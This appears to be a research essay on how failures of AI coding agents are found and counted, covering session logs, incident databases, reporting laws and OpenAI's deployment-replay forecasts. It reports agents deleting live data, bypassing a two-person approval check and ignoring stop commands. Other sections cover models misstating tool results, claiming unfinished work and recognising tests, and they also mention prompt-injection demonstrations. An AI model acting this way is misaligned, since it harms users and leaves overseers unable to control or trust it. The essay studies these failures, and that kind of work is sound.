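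In the September data, people deleted about 30% of the agent's lines before committing, and the agent rewrote another 8%. Baumann and colleagues checked 100 of the deletions by hand to see whether people had only moved or reworded the code. In 92 cases, nothing like the deleted code appeared in the commit. The measure therefore seems to detect discarded code correctly, but it doesn't show why people discarded it. A developer may delete a wrong answer, a temporary script she has finished using, or a good solution to a problem she no longer has.

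The survival of an agent's code is weak evidence of its quality. In sessions where the agent wrote more than 99% of the committed code, 65.0% of its lines survived, compared with 55.9% where people and agents wrote the code together. Yet a security scanner found 0.47 new weaknesses per 1,000 lines in the commits written almost entirely by the agent, and 0.15 in the shared ones. Scanners raise false alarms, and a single rule about project settings accounted for a third of the findings. Still, people kept the largest share of the agent's code in the sessions where the scanner found the most weaknesses per line, which suggests that survival partly measures how closely people reviewed the code.

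SWE-chat also misses many of the sessions that went worst. Entire publishes a log when the developer commits code, so the dataset may not include sessions in which she abandoned all of the agent's work. A model gave the recorded sessions an average success score of 73.2 out of 100. Baumann and colleagues calculate that if 30% of all sessions had been abandoned and deserved a score of zero, the true average would be 51.2. Anthropic's own records include abandoned sessions. In the June study, novices gave up without any code in 19% of the sessions that ran into trouble, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else.

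In *Evolving with AI*, Sergeyuk, Huang and colleagues (2026) analysed about 152 million events from the logs of JetBrains, a company that makes code editors. The events came from 800 developers between October 2022 and October 2024. Half of the developers had used JetBrains' AI assistant every month from April 2024, and half had never used it. The researchers also surveyed a separate group of 62 developers who had used AI for coding. The word "deletion" means something different in the JetBrains logs. The first two columns of figures show how much the average monthly count changed from one month to the next.

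| Event | AI users | Non-users | What the survey found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characters typed | +587 | +75 | 82% said their productivity had risen |
| Deletions | +102 | +7.6 | 44% said they edited their code more, 50% saw no change |
| Debugging sessions started | No clear trend | −0.46 | 48% said code quality had risen, 10% said it had fallen |
| Returns to the editor from another window | +6.4 | −7.6 | 26% said they switched tasks more, 21% less, 53% saw no change |

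A deletion is a press of the backspace or delete key, or an undo, so correcting a typing error counts the same as undoing a 50-line suggestion. People who type more also delete more. AI users made about 17 extra deletions for every 100 extra characters they typed, and non-users made about 10, so more typing explains much, but not all, of the gap in deletions between the groups.

Sergeyuk and colleagues argue that AI changed people's work in ways they didn't notice. Developers do misjudge AI's effects, as METR's first trial found, but the difference between the survey and the logs is weak evidence of this, because the two covered different people and measured different things. Some of the changes were also easy to miss. The monthly number of window switches rose by 6.4 each month, which after two years came to about seven more per working day. The non-users may have used other companies' AI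 tools, and the logs end before coding agents became common.

### Changes that only an organisation's records show

Some effects of agents aren't visible in any single session. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

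The company reached its target in the tenth month. To estimate how much AI contributed, the researchers compared the change in each developer's output after they started using AI with the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same in those months. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started and reached about 1.5 times its earlier level with continued use. The rest of the increase occurred across all developers at the same time, so this comparison can't measure how much of it was due to AI.

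By the end, the company was producing 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many people were reviewing them. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as many to handle, and the company relied increasingly on automatic reviews:

| Share of pull requests with | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a reviewer | 39% | 21% |
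| Approval by a person without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automatic AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

These shares understate the change because the total also grew. For every 100 pull requests at the start, 11 had no human review. By the end, each 100 had grown to about 310, and about 99 of those had no human review, a roughly ninefold increase.

The company's target was based on the number of merged pull requests, so it reflected the faster output but not the change in reviewing. Comparing individual pull requests would not have shown the change either, because human review declined both for those labelled as AI-written and for the others. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, the two kinds were about equally likely to get a human review.

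The study found no sign that quality suffered. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature soon after merging AI-written code. This is decent evidence that quality did not suddenly collapse. But someone has to notice a fault before reversing the change that caused it, and He and colleagues say their measures miss production failures and code that is hard to maintain. The payroll company's figures would also have looked good, because the harmful edit had no pull request to reverse.

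In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed work from the first line of code to the finished product. They combined public GitHub activity with Microsoft's internal records of which developers had adopted which AI tools, covering more than 100,000 people. They matched each adopter with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, so that fewer people in the comparison group would already be using AI privately.

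Developers who had adopted every generation of tools, including agents that work unattended, made 180% more commits, worked on 50% more projects and published 30% more releases. The researchers also found more new apps in four app marketplaces since mid-2025, but no increase in how much people used them in their first three months.

Demirer and colleagues think human work further along, such as reviewing and releasing software, limits the benefit of faster coding. In their model, each stage combines the output X of the previous stage with human effort H. A simplified version with one stage, equal weights and their estimate of how easily one input can replace the other (an elasticity of substitution of 0.25) is:

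Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

When code X and human effort H are both 1, output Y is 1. If AI doubles X and H stays the same, Y rises to 1.21. Even unlimited code would raise Y only to 1.26. A company that judges its agents by how much code they produce could therefore greatly overestimate how much they add to output.

The gap between commits and releases doesn't prove that the extra code was bad. A release can bundle any number of commits, and people may take time to discover a new app. The study also leaves out software that companies build for internal use, and it measures quality only indirectly, through ratings and downloads.

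### What outsiders can see

Both studies relied on records that a company chose to share. Researchers without such access look for traces of agents in public code. *Agentic Much?* (2026) points out that agents leave many traces, such as configuration files and credits in commits, while older tools that complete a line as the programmer types leave none.

*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) examined 220,612 pull requests from 489 popular Python projects. The study identified pull requests from OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and Cursor by the names of their branches (separate copies of the code), Devin's by its account, and Claude Code's by a line crediting Claude as co-author. It found 9,428 agent-written pull requests this way, including 6,057 from Codex and 219 from Claude Code.

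Mazloomzadeh and colleagues counted almost everything else as human work. If a developer had removed the line crediting Claude, the pull request would have gone into the human group. They found that agents' code was no more likely than people's to introduce bugs. They may be right, but mixing unmarked agent work into the human group would tend to hide any difference.

Companies can also let outsiders choose the research questions. In spring 2026, Anthropic allowed three research groups, from Stanford, Oxford and METR, to design their own studies of how people use Claude and run them through Anthropic Insights (Anthropic's appendix to *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude*, 2026). This is an improvement, because a company has an interest in which questions researchers ask about its product. But the groups worked with summaries of one company's data, so they could not check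 a doubtful label against the original conversation.

### Failures that look like normal work

The June study counts a session as a "verified success" only if a model judges that the user achieved the goal and the log contains hard evidence, such as passing tests, a matching commit or the user's explicit confirmation. By this measure, 28% to 33% of sessions succeeded when the user had at least an intermediate grasp of the task. If partial successes count and hard evidence isn't required, the figure is over 90%. Most sessions meet the looser definition but not the strict one, so a success rate for agents means little without its definition.

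The payroll session would probably pass the strict test, because the agent fixed the bug, its new test passed, and the developer committed the code. Anthropic says it can't observe what happens after a session ends. A silent failure produces the same events as a success, so collecting more of these sessions would make the success rate more precise but not more accurate.

The meaning of a logged event can also change when the product changes. By default, Claude Code requires the user to approve every command and file change. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes a newer option in which a classifier checks each action for danger before it runs, so the user has to approve far fewer actions. A researcher who counted auto mode sessions as fully auto-approved would report that supervision was declining, even if some users had switched from no checks to automatic ones.

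Airlines have dealt with related problems for decades through flight-data monitoring. A recorder stores readings such as speed, altitude and bank angle throughout each flight. Software then flags every "exceedance", where readings fall outside limits the airline has set in advance, such as when a plane descends too fast near the ground. Analysts can then work out how often each kind occurs per 1,000 flights. If a crew made the mistake that investigators suspected at Strasbourg but corrected it in time, the pilots might never report it, though the descent rate would probably trigger a flag.

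A company could set similar limits for its agents, such as flagging any approval that takes less than three seconds or any command that changes live data. The payroll session would trigger both flags. Engineers know a good deal about which descent rates are dangerous, and the same limit suits many flights, but changing a live employee record is routine in most weeks and harmful just before a pay run. Flagging every such change would raise mostly false alarms, and reviewers might soon approve those without looking too. Someone also has to think of each limit in advance, as with the checks in a benchmark's grader.

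Anthropic designed Clio to avoid that last problem. Clio groups conversations by what they have in common, so, according to Anthropic, researchers don't need to know what they are looking for, as they do with evaluations and some other methods. This helps them discover what large numbers of people do with an agent, but it is less useful for finding one bad outcome. Clio would probably put the payroll session in a large group of ordinary bug fixes.

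The evidence of the payroll failure is in a different system. On Friday, the payroll program would log eleven usernames it couldn't match. Anthropic would never see that log, but the company has both logs, and an engineer who compared them could trace the missing salaries to Wednesday's command within minutes. She would have little reason to do so until somebody complained about not being paid.

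## Incident databases

Eleven people complained on Friday that they hadn't been paid. Their complaints would give the payroll company a reason to compare its logs, and the failure could eventually be recorded in an incident database. Because these databases draw on many companies, they can include failures too rare to turn up in one company's diary or logs. But a failure is recorded only if people notice it, make it public and describe it well enough for others to use.

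Three general databases draw on published reports. The AI Incident Database groups reports about the same event into one record. AIAAIC (the AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incident and Controversy repository) also covers public controversies about automated systems. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic policy organisation, runs a monitor that groups news articles into incidents and hazards (events that could have caused harm). *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports 2,249 records in AIAAIC and 1,505 in the AI Incident Database in June 2026.

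*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer catalogue that focuses on agents, with 487 records of events that became public between 2022 and early September 2026.

### From an event to a record

The payroll failure could be missed at any stage before it reaches one of these databases. First, someone has to recognise it as an agent's failure. If the payroll staff re-enter eleven usernames and pay everyone on Monday, the company may blame bad data and never look at Wednesday's session. Some failures also do harm for a while before anyone notices. Wang, Zhu and colleagues describe an app-building agent from Lovable that wrote a login check that blocked authorised users and let everyone else in. More than 170 apps went out with this fault, and one of them exposed 18,697 user records.

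Next, someone has to make the failure public. The payroll company has little to gain from telling its customers that an agent changed live records before a pay run. The three database deletions became well known because the people who lost data spoke about them publicly. Kumar and colleagues add that people seldom report safeguards that worked, so incident databases probably contain few near misses.

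A curator then has to find the report. Kumar and colleagues searched 17 kinds of source, including security advisories, legal records and the press, and found 602 candidates. They searched in English, and set aside another 52 leads because they couldn't retrieve a supporting source.

Even a failure recorded in a database can be hard to find. Wang, Zhu and colleagues looked for agent failures in AIAAIC and the AI Incident Database by searching for product names, an "agentic" tag, and the words "agent" and "bot" in titles. They then read a random 280 of the 2,775 records the search had not returned and found that 23 belonged in their study. If the sample is typical, the search missed about 230 failures, compared with the 695 it found.

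Several reports often describe the same event, so the curator merges them to avoid counting it more than once. This reduced the registry's 602 candidates to 487 records. But the number of records doesn't reflect the scale of each event, because a malware campaign with many victims counts the same as one person's lost files.

Finally, the curator fills in fields such as how the failure began and which safeguards were in place. For 390 of the 487 records, the sources contained no information about how any safeguard performed, and Kumar and colleagues could not establish the agent's tool access for any of the 487.

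The fields also depend on judgement. One person assigned or settled the registry's labels. A second person checked all of them but could see the first person's choices, so nobody knows how often the two would have agreed independently. Wang, Zhu and colleagues used a better check, in which two of them coded 139 incidents separately. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, ranged from 0.74 to 0.93 across the failure modes. Kappa is 0 when people agree only as often as chance would produce and 1 when they always agree. Their labels are therefore fairly reliable summaries of the published reports, but they can't capture facts the reports left out.

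### Why harm seems to rise with autonomy

The Agent Incident Registry separates realised harm, where somebody suffered a consequence, from demonstrations that harm was possible. The Replit deletion counts as realised harm. In June 2025, researchers showed that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data without the user clicking on anything in it. Nobody documented a customer losing data this way, so the registry lists it as a demonstration.

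In 336 of the 487 records, a system built on generative AI took the action itself, and 81 of these (24%) involved realised harm. Kumar and colleagues also labelled how independently the system acted in each event. Copilot was an "assistant" in the email case. Replit's agent was "semi-autonomous" because it ran several important commands without approval during a job Lemkin had given it. A bot that chose and published posts with no person involved was "fully autonomous". The share of records with realised harm rises from 8% for assistants and approval-gated systems to 54% for fully autonomous ones.

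It is tempting to conclude that more autonomous agents are more dangerous. Regrouping the registry's own counts shows why that doesn't follow:

| | Assistant | Approval required | Semi-autonomous | Fully autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All records | 83 | 25 | 169 | 59 |
| Records with realised harm | 7 (8%) | 2 (8%) | 40 (24%) | 32 (54%) |
| Records of real attacks or accidents | 7 (8%) | 2 (8%) | 52 (31%) | 33 (56%) |
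| Harm among real attacks or accidents | 6 of 7 | 2 of 2 | 40 of 52 | 30 of 33 |
| Harm among research demonstrations and disclosed weaknesses | 1 of 76 | 0 of 23 | 0 of 117 | 2 of 26 |

Almost every real attack or accident in the registry did harm, whatever the level of autonomy, and almost no demonstration did. The second and third rows rise together because the mixture of records changes. Most of the registry's records on assistants are research into their weaknesses, while most of its records on fully autonomous systems are news of things that went wrong. When Kumar and colleagues reweighted the full catalogue so that each level had the same mixture, the shares were 42%, 41%, 34% and 45%.

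The registry also doesn't show how many jobs AI systems did in total, so its 32 harmful records for fully autonomous systems could come from 10,000 jobs or 10 billion. Accidents often get into the registry because they caused harm, since few people write about an agent that almost deleted something. These records therefore can't show whether autonomy increases risk, though it may well do so.

Even the overall share of records involving realised harm, 24%, depends on who publishes reports. One security research website supplied 75 of the 336 records, and none of those 75 involved realised harm. Excluding that site raises the share to 31%, and excluding the ten largest sources raises it to 40%.

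All five members of the team work for Anaconda, which sells agent-security products and so benefits if agents look dangerous. They disclose their employment as a conflict of interest that bears on what they collected and how they labelled it. In the paper's favour, they argue against the most alarming reading of their own numbers.

The registry is more useful for finding gaps in tests. The full catalogue includes 92 failures with no attacker, of which 87 caused harm. Only 38 of the 92 resemble the payroll failure. Of the rest, 44 involve physical machines without generative AI, and in ten the agent did not take the action itself. Kumar and colleagues compared the registry with InjecAgent, a benchmark of 1,054 cases in which an attacker hides instructions in the output of one of the agent's tools. An agent could resist all 1,054 attacks and still damage live records during routine work without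 any attacker. One well-documented accident is enough to establish this gap, so the missing denominator doesn't matter here.

### What the user could see or stop

Wang, Zhu and colleagues studied how failures between people and agents change as agents act more independently. Their searches produced 979 records. They removed 29 duplicates and rejected 255 others because the system wasn't an agent, nothing had gone wrong, or the harm hadn't arisen between the agent and the people using or encountering it. Two of the researchers described what had broken down in a random sample of 200 of the remaining incidents, grouped the descriptions, and revised the groups more than 16 times. This process produced 12 failure modes.

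They coded autonomy as low in 453 incidents, where a person took part in each of the system's contributions, and as high in 242, where the system made decisions and acted on them while the person delegated, approved or watched. An incident can appear in more than one row below.

| Failure mode | Low | High | Example at high autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear role | 63 | 25 | Reddit users took a bot's comments for a person's for about a week |
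| Unclear source of information | 184 | 40 | GitHub Copilot allegedly reproduced open-source code without its licence terms |
| Limited visibility | 19 | 19 | Claude Cowork removed about 15 years of family photographs while tidying a desktop |
| Insufficient control | 45 | 36 | Replit's agent deleted data during a freeze |
| Action beyond the request | 170 | 91 | OpenAI's Operator bought a dozen eggs when asked to find cheap ones |
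| Undetected failure | 114 | 38 | Lovable's agent reversed a login check |
| No time to intervene | 6 | 54 | A Cursor agent deleted PocketOS's data in about nine seconds |
| Failed stop or handover | 25 | 17 | An OpenClaw agent went on deleting emails after its user told it to stop |
| No effective repair | 22 | 20 | Google's Antigravity agent wiped a drive and bypassed the recycle bin |
| Drift over time | 43 | 13 | Customers gradually talked a Claude shopkeeper into giving away its stock |
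| Authority that spread | 16 | 28 | Amazon's Kiro agent used an engineer's access to get past a two-person check |
| Unhealthy dependency | 49 | 5 | A Tesla driver held the wheel for 25 seconds of the 37 minutes that Autopilot was on before a fatal crash |

All 12 failure modes occurred at both levels of autonomy. Wang, Zhu and colleagues conclude that lowering autonomy changes the form of a failure rather than preventing it. That conclusion is too strong, because a collection of failures can't show how many failures lower autonomy would have prevented.

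The finding also depends on broad categories and a broad definition of an agent. The low-autonomy incidents include an Amazon Alexa that played loud music at 2 a.m. and newspaper articles that ChatGPT invented. Neither involved a model using tools in repeated steps to pursue a goal. Wang, Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that they built the categories mostly from low-autonomy cases, which made it less likely that high-autonomy cases would need a new one. The incidents span 2016 to 2026, and most of the high-autonomy ones are recent, so the comparison is partly between older and newer products.

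Only two modes were more common at high autonomy than at low. The difference is larger for time to intervene, where 54 of the 60 incidents involved high autonomy. This is partly true by definition, since a person who takes part in every step usually has a chance to object.

Their criticism of the databases is more convincing. They found that neither AIAAIC nor the AI Incident Database records how autonomous the agent was, how many actions it took between the last human input and the harm, whether there was an approval step, whether anyone could undo the result, or who was harmed, though Kumar and colleagues note that the AI Incident Database has an optional field for autonomy. Readers therefore often can't tell what the user could have seen or stopped.

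Adding such fields would help, but a simple yes or no could mislead by correctly recording that a safeguard existed without showing that the agent bypassed it. In December 2025, Amazon's Kiro agent received an engineer's elevated access when it was assigned to fix a bug. Changes to the live system normally needed two people's approval, but the engineer's access let the agent bypass this. It deleted and rebuilt part of the system, which took an Amazon cloud service offline in mainland China for about 13 hours.

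The same goes for the payroll failure. Its record could correctly state that a developer had approved all four commands, but it could include the meeting only if someone asked her.

### Estimating what both databases missed

Wang, Zhu and colleagues also checked how much the two databases overlap. They took the incidents with "agent" in their titles, 20 from AIAAIC and 16 from the AI Incident Database, and found only six in both. They concluded that neither database was sufficient on its own.

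The same numbers give a rough estimate of how many such incidents are in neither database. The method, capture-recapture, is common in ecology. To count the fish in a lake, a biologist catches some, marks them and lets them go, then sees what share of a second catch has marks. Here, six of the 16 incidents in the AI Incident Database, or 37.5%, also appear in AIAAIC. If AIAAIC has the same share of all such incidents, its 20 are 37.5% of the total:

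N ≈ (n₁ × n₂) / m = (20 × 16) / 6 ≈ 53

where n₁ and n₂ are the lengths of the two lists and m is the number of incidents on both. Together the lists contain 30 different incidents, so about 23 would be missing from both. With so few incidents the estimate is very uncertain. A version of the formula that corrects for small samples gives 50, with a 95% interval that runs from the 30 already known to about 72.

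The formula assumes that being in one database doesn't make an incident more likely to be in the other. But both databases draw on the press, so they tend to include the same famous failures and miss the same obscure ones, which makes the estimate too low. Suppose there were 100 incidents and newspapers covered 50 of them. If each database caught 40% of the covered incidents and 4% of the rest, each would have 22. They would share about eight, and the formula would give about 60 incidents instead of 100.

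Matching by title could instead make the estimate too high. AIAAIC's entry on the Replit deletion is called "AI coding assistant deletes company database", so a search for "agent" in titles would miss it. If the check compared only the two short lists, it could have missed shared incidents for this reason. Suppose AIAAIC has three more of the AI Incident Database's 16 incidents under titles without the word "agent". The lists would then have 23 and 16 incidents, with nine in common, and the estimate would fall to 41.

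The larger search shows that the method can give unreliable estimates. Wang, Zhu and colleagues found only 29 duplicates among all 979 records, which would imply more than 7,000 incidents in total, probably far too many. They took their product names from AIAAIC's own records, so the search may have returned rather different parts of the two databases. Many of the 979 records also turned out not to be agent failures.

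Kumar and colleagues found 115 duplicates in their own search but declined to draw this kind of inference. They say that their sources overlap and weren't sampled at random, so the duplicates can't be used to estimate how many events nobody disclosed. The same objection applies to the figure of 53, which at best estimates how many incidents could have reached a database through the usual channels. If the payroll company keeps quiet, its failure has no chance of entering either list, so comparing the lists can't account for it.

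### Reporting by pilots and hospital staff

Pilots have been able to report their own mistakes to the Aviation Safety Reporting System since the 1970s. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can punish pilots who break its rules, so they had reason not to report their mistakes to it. *Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* recounts that the FAA therefore asked NASA, which has no power to enforce those rules, to collect and analyse the reports.

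Reporting is voluntary, and NASA removes the names of people and companies. According to NASA (2021), the FAA will not use a report for disciplinary action. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* adds that the FAA's policy is to waive sanctions for people who file one. The FAA's *Business Rules* exclude accidents and crimes from this protection.

At least two qualified people assess each report, according to SKYbrary's *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*. FAA's *NASA Reporting* argues for the system on the grounds that a pilot can explain what she misunderstood, which flight data can't show. It describes reports as complementary to monitoring data.

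The reports don't show how often mistakes happen, and SKYbrary warns that people have often wrongly treated them as a statistically valid dataset. Fewer than 20% of the reports enter the database, according to the FAA. The protection from punishment probably also affects what pilots report, because a pilot who may have broken a rule has more reason to file than one who was only confused.

If a similar system existed for agents, the payroll developer might be willing to describe the four commands she approved without reading. But the aviation system protects pilots from their regulator, and she would mainly fear her employer. A promise of confidentiality like NASA's would help her only if nobody at the company could recognise the incident from her report. She might also need a promise from the company, like the one airlines make to crews before an observer joins them in the cockpit.

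Hospitals provide a measure of how much voluntary reporting misses. In 2012 the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) took harm that it had already identified in a national sample of Medicare patients and asked the hospitals for their incident reports on it. HHS OIG's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* gives this breakdown:

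| What happened to the harm event | Share of events |
|---|---|
| The hospital's incident reporting system captured it | 14% |
| Staff did not think of it as something to report | 61% |
| Staff usually reported such events but did not this time | 25% |

Every hospital in the study had a reporting system. The main problem was that staff didn't recognise most of the harm as reportable, perhaps because some of it looked like a normal complication of treatment. Developers may well treat agents' mistakes the same way, fixing them as routine problems without recording them. Hospital administrators knew their counts were incomplete, but HHS OIG reports that they relied on the systems anyway because they valued staff members' accounts.

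The inspector general repeated the study with patients discharged in October 2018. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* reports a better result, but it also counts other monitoring systems, so the two studies don't show how much staff reporting improved. According to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*, hospitals definitely missed 49% of 266 events, and it was unclear whether they had captured another 16%. They were no more likely to capture severe harm than temporary harm, which suggests that incident databases can miss serious failures as well as minor ones.

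Other studies compare reports with a systematic search of patients' charts. Reviewers look for "triggers", such as an abnormal laboratory result or a blood transfusion, and closely read the charts that contain them. *Estonian adverse events study for multimorbid patients using Estonian Trigger Tool* cites a 2016 review which concluded that voluntary reports include about 4% of the events found by this method.

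Agent incident databases may miss an even larger share of failures than hospital reporting systems do. A hospital's report only has to reach its own safety office, whereas an agent failure usually has to become public before a database includes it. The hospital figures are therefore not a sound basis for multiplying the number of recorded agent incidents by 7 or 25.

A company could adapt the hospital method by reading recent sessions after an emergency restore from backup or a sudden rise in unmatched payroll records. It could also read a fixed number of random sessions each month to estimate how often failures occur. *Characterisations of adverse events detected in a university hospital* (Rutberg, Borgstedt Risberg and colleagues, 2014) describes a Swedish hospital where reviewers read 20 random records a month for four years. A patient's chart often shows how the treatment turned out because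 it also records later care, but a session log ends with the session, so reviewers would have to trace the changed records through other systems themselves.

### Which failures the law requires companies to report

Mandatory reporting could fill some of these gaps, but as of December 2026 few laws require it for AI incidents, and those that do cover much more serious events than a missed salary.

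| Duty | Applies in December 2026? | Who has to report |
|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk systems | No | Providers of those systems |
| EU, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Yes | Providers of those models |
| California | Yes | Developers of frontier models |
| New York | No, starts on 1 January 2027 | Large developers of frontier models |

The EU's AI Act will require providers of "high-risk" systems to report serious incidents. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which came into force in July, postponed the rules for these systems. According to Latvijas Banka's *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, the reporting duty will now start on 2 December 2027 for systems used in listed areas, such as education and employment, and on 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products.

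Freshfields, a law firm, lists four outcomes that make an incident serious: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Paying eleven salaries late would almost certainly not qualify. Deleting a company's database might count as serious harm to property, but DLA Piper (2025) notes that the Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined. An ordinary coding agent may not even be a high-risk system.

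A separate duty requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. The July changes left oversight of general-purpose models mostly unchanged, and the AI Office was due to take on its full enforcement role on 2 August 2026, according to ComplexDiscovery. This duty could apply to the company that provides an agent's model, but again only for serious incidents.

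California's law took effect on 1 January 2026. McKay's *Gov. Newsom Signs SB 53, Establishing AI Safety Reporting Requirements* explains that the law is aimed mainly at companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using at least 10²⁶ calculations. These companies must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger.

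Summaries of the law differ on which losses of control over a model count. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* includes those that cause injury or major property damage, while Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) mentions only death or bodily injury. The law also covers catastrophic risks that materialize, serious harm from tampering with a model, and models that deliberately evade their developer's safeguards. The payroll failure meets none of these tests under either summary. At most, one could argue that the PocketOS deletion qualifies under the broader one.

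The law exempts the individual reports from public records requests, according to Plural Policy's summary, so researchers won't see them. The state must begin publishing anonymised annual summaries by 1 January 2027, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*.

New York's law takes effect on the same day. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the same revenue threshold as California's, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that developers have 72 hours to report an incident. Both states also let the public submit reports. That could help when a developer doesn't know about an incident, since developers usually can't see what happens after a session ends.

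None of these laws requires the payroll company to tell anyone about the missing salaries. Even when the law requires a report, an organization may not file one. In the inspector general's later hospital study, federal or state rules required hospitals to report 15 of the 94 harm events they had captured, and Fierce Healthcare reports that they disclosed five.

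## Turning field records back into tests

Once it knew about the missing salaries, the payroll company could easily test for the same mistake. Its engineers could copy Wednesday's session up to the request to clean up the usernames, add a practice database and a copy of the payroll program, and run every new agent through it. The strongest argument against relying on field observation is that once somebody has found a failure, a test can repeat it with little effort, as often as needed, and with one condition changed at a time.

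Researchers turn field records into tests in two main ways. Deployment simulation replays a large sample of ordinary conversations using a new model, and incident replay rebuilds individual failures from published reports.

### Replaying ordinary conversations

In June 2026 OpenAI published a method for forecasting how often a new model will misbehave. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

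1. Draw a random sample of users' messages from recent conversations with the current model, and keep each conversation up to and including that message.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Run an automated audit that searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour nobody has listed yet.
4. Fix a grading prompt for each kind of misbehaviour and measure how many replies contain it. That rate is the forecast.
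5. After release, run the same graders on the new model's real conversations and compare the results.

Random sampling of real conversations comes close to Brunswik's representative design, and nobody has to foresee what triggers a failure. If the sample included the payroll session, cut off after the developer's second request, the new model would get both that request and her rule about Friday, even if no test designer had noticed that they conflict.

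The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering four models, and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven involved content that the model shouldn't produce, and most of the others were forms of dishonesty. The main test was a forecast for GPT-5.4 based on conversations with GPT-5.2. These are four of the results, per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2's actual rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's actual rate |
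|---|---|---|---|
| Misstated or invented a tool's results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Claimed to have finished work it hadn't done | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Stated as true something its own reasoning treated as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Used the web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast was almost exactly right about the tripling of false claims about tools, but it predicted that fabricated facts would halve, and they increased. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across all the forecasts, so a true rate of 10 would typically be forecast as about 15 or 7.

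Williams and colleagues compared replay with one of OpenAI's existing safety tests, which uses hard prompts from conversations where earlier models had misbehaved. They compared the two methods on nine kinds of forbidden content across three releases. When the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases (92%) and the hard prompts in 7 (54%). Three of the hard prompts' six misses came from one category where no model failed on them, so they could not predict a direction. Across all 27 cases, including those with smaller changes, replay was correct in 20 and the hard prompts in 16.

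Replay did about as well overall as a simpler forecast that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2. Replay was closer for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was slightly worse. It was closer for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the 9 that changed less. That makes it useful for warning of large changes, though before a release nobody knows which warnings are correct.

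The final GPT-5.4 forecast was also made after the model's release. Williams and colleagues had registered predictions beforehand, but they then improved the replay software and registered new ones before looking at the outcomes. They later corrected errors in the comparison figures, including one that had made their method look better than it was. They disclose all of this, and the test still seems fair.

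The worst error was for the browser habit, which the researchers call "calculator hacking". Replay predicted that it would nearly disappear, but the actual rate was 21 times the forecast. To find out why, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. Both the model and the conversations now matched real use, so any large remaining difference had to come from the replay software. That difference explained most of the biggest errors, and without it the worst one would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect that the replayed model ran through different software from ChatGPT's, and they have since fixed the mismatch. The error still matters to anyone who replays agents, because the habit depended on a tool.

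Calculator hacking is also the best evidence that the audit in step three can work. It first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the researchers later found that auditing replayed conversations would have revealed it before release. A single, fairly common behavior is weak evidence, but it suggests that developers can find some new failures in ordinary records without waiting for an accident.

The main forecasts left out OpenAI's coding agent, its business customers, other companies' products built on its models, and any conversation with an attached file. They also replayed only one reply. The payroll developer's session would not have been in the sample.

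### Whether a model can recognise a test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. The test would then lack ecological validity in Bronfenbrenner's sense, because its designers would wrongly assume the model was responding as it does to ordinary users. To measure this risk, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 read records of its own runs and classify each one as real use or a test. They also used a monitor to search the original runs for reasoning about grading or oversight.

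| Source of the run | Classified as a test | Reasoned about grading or oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.4% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.1% | 0.08% |
| SWE-bench | 100% | 29% |
| OpenAI's private coding benchmark | 99.5% | 17% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 62% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 76% |

Across all the ordinary evaluations, the model recognised between 98.9% and 100% of runs as tests. The clues were often obvious, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". Most of the real conversations it mistook for tests seem to have come from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

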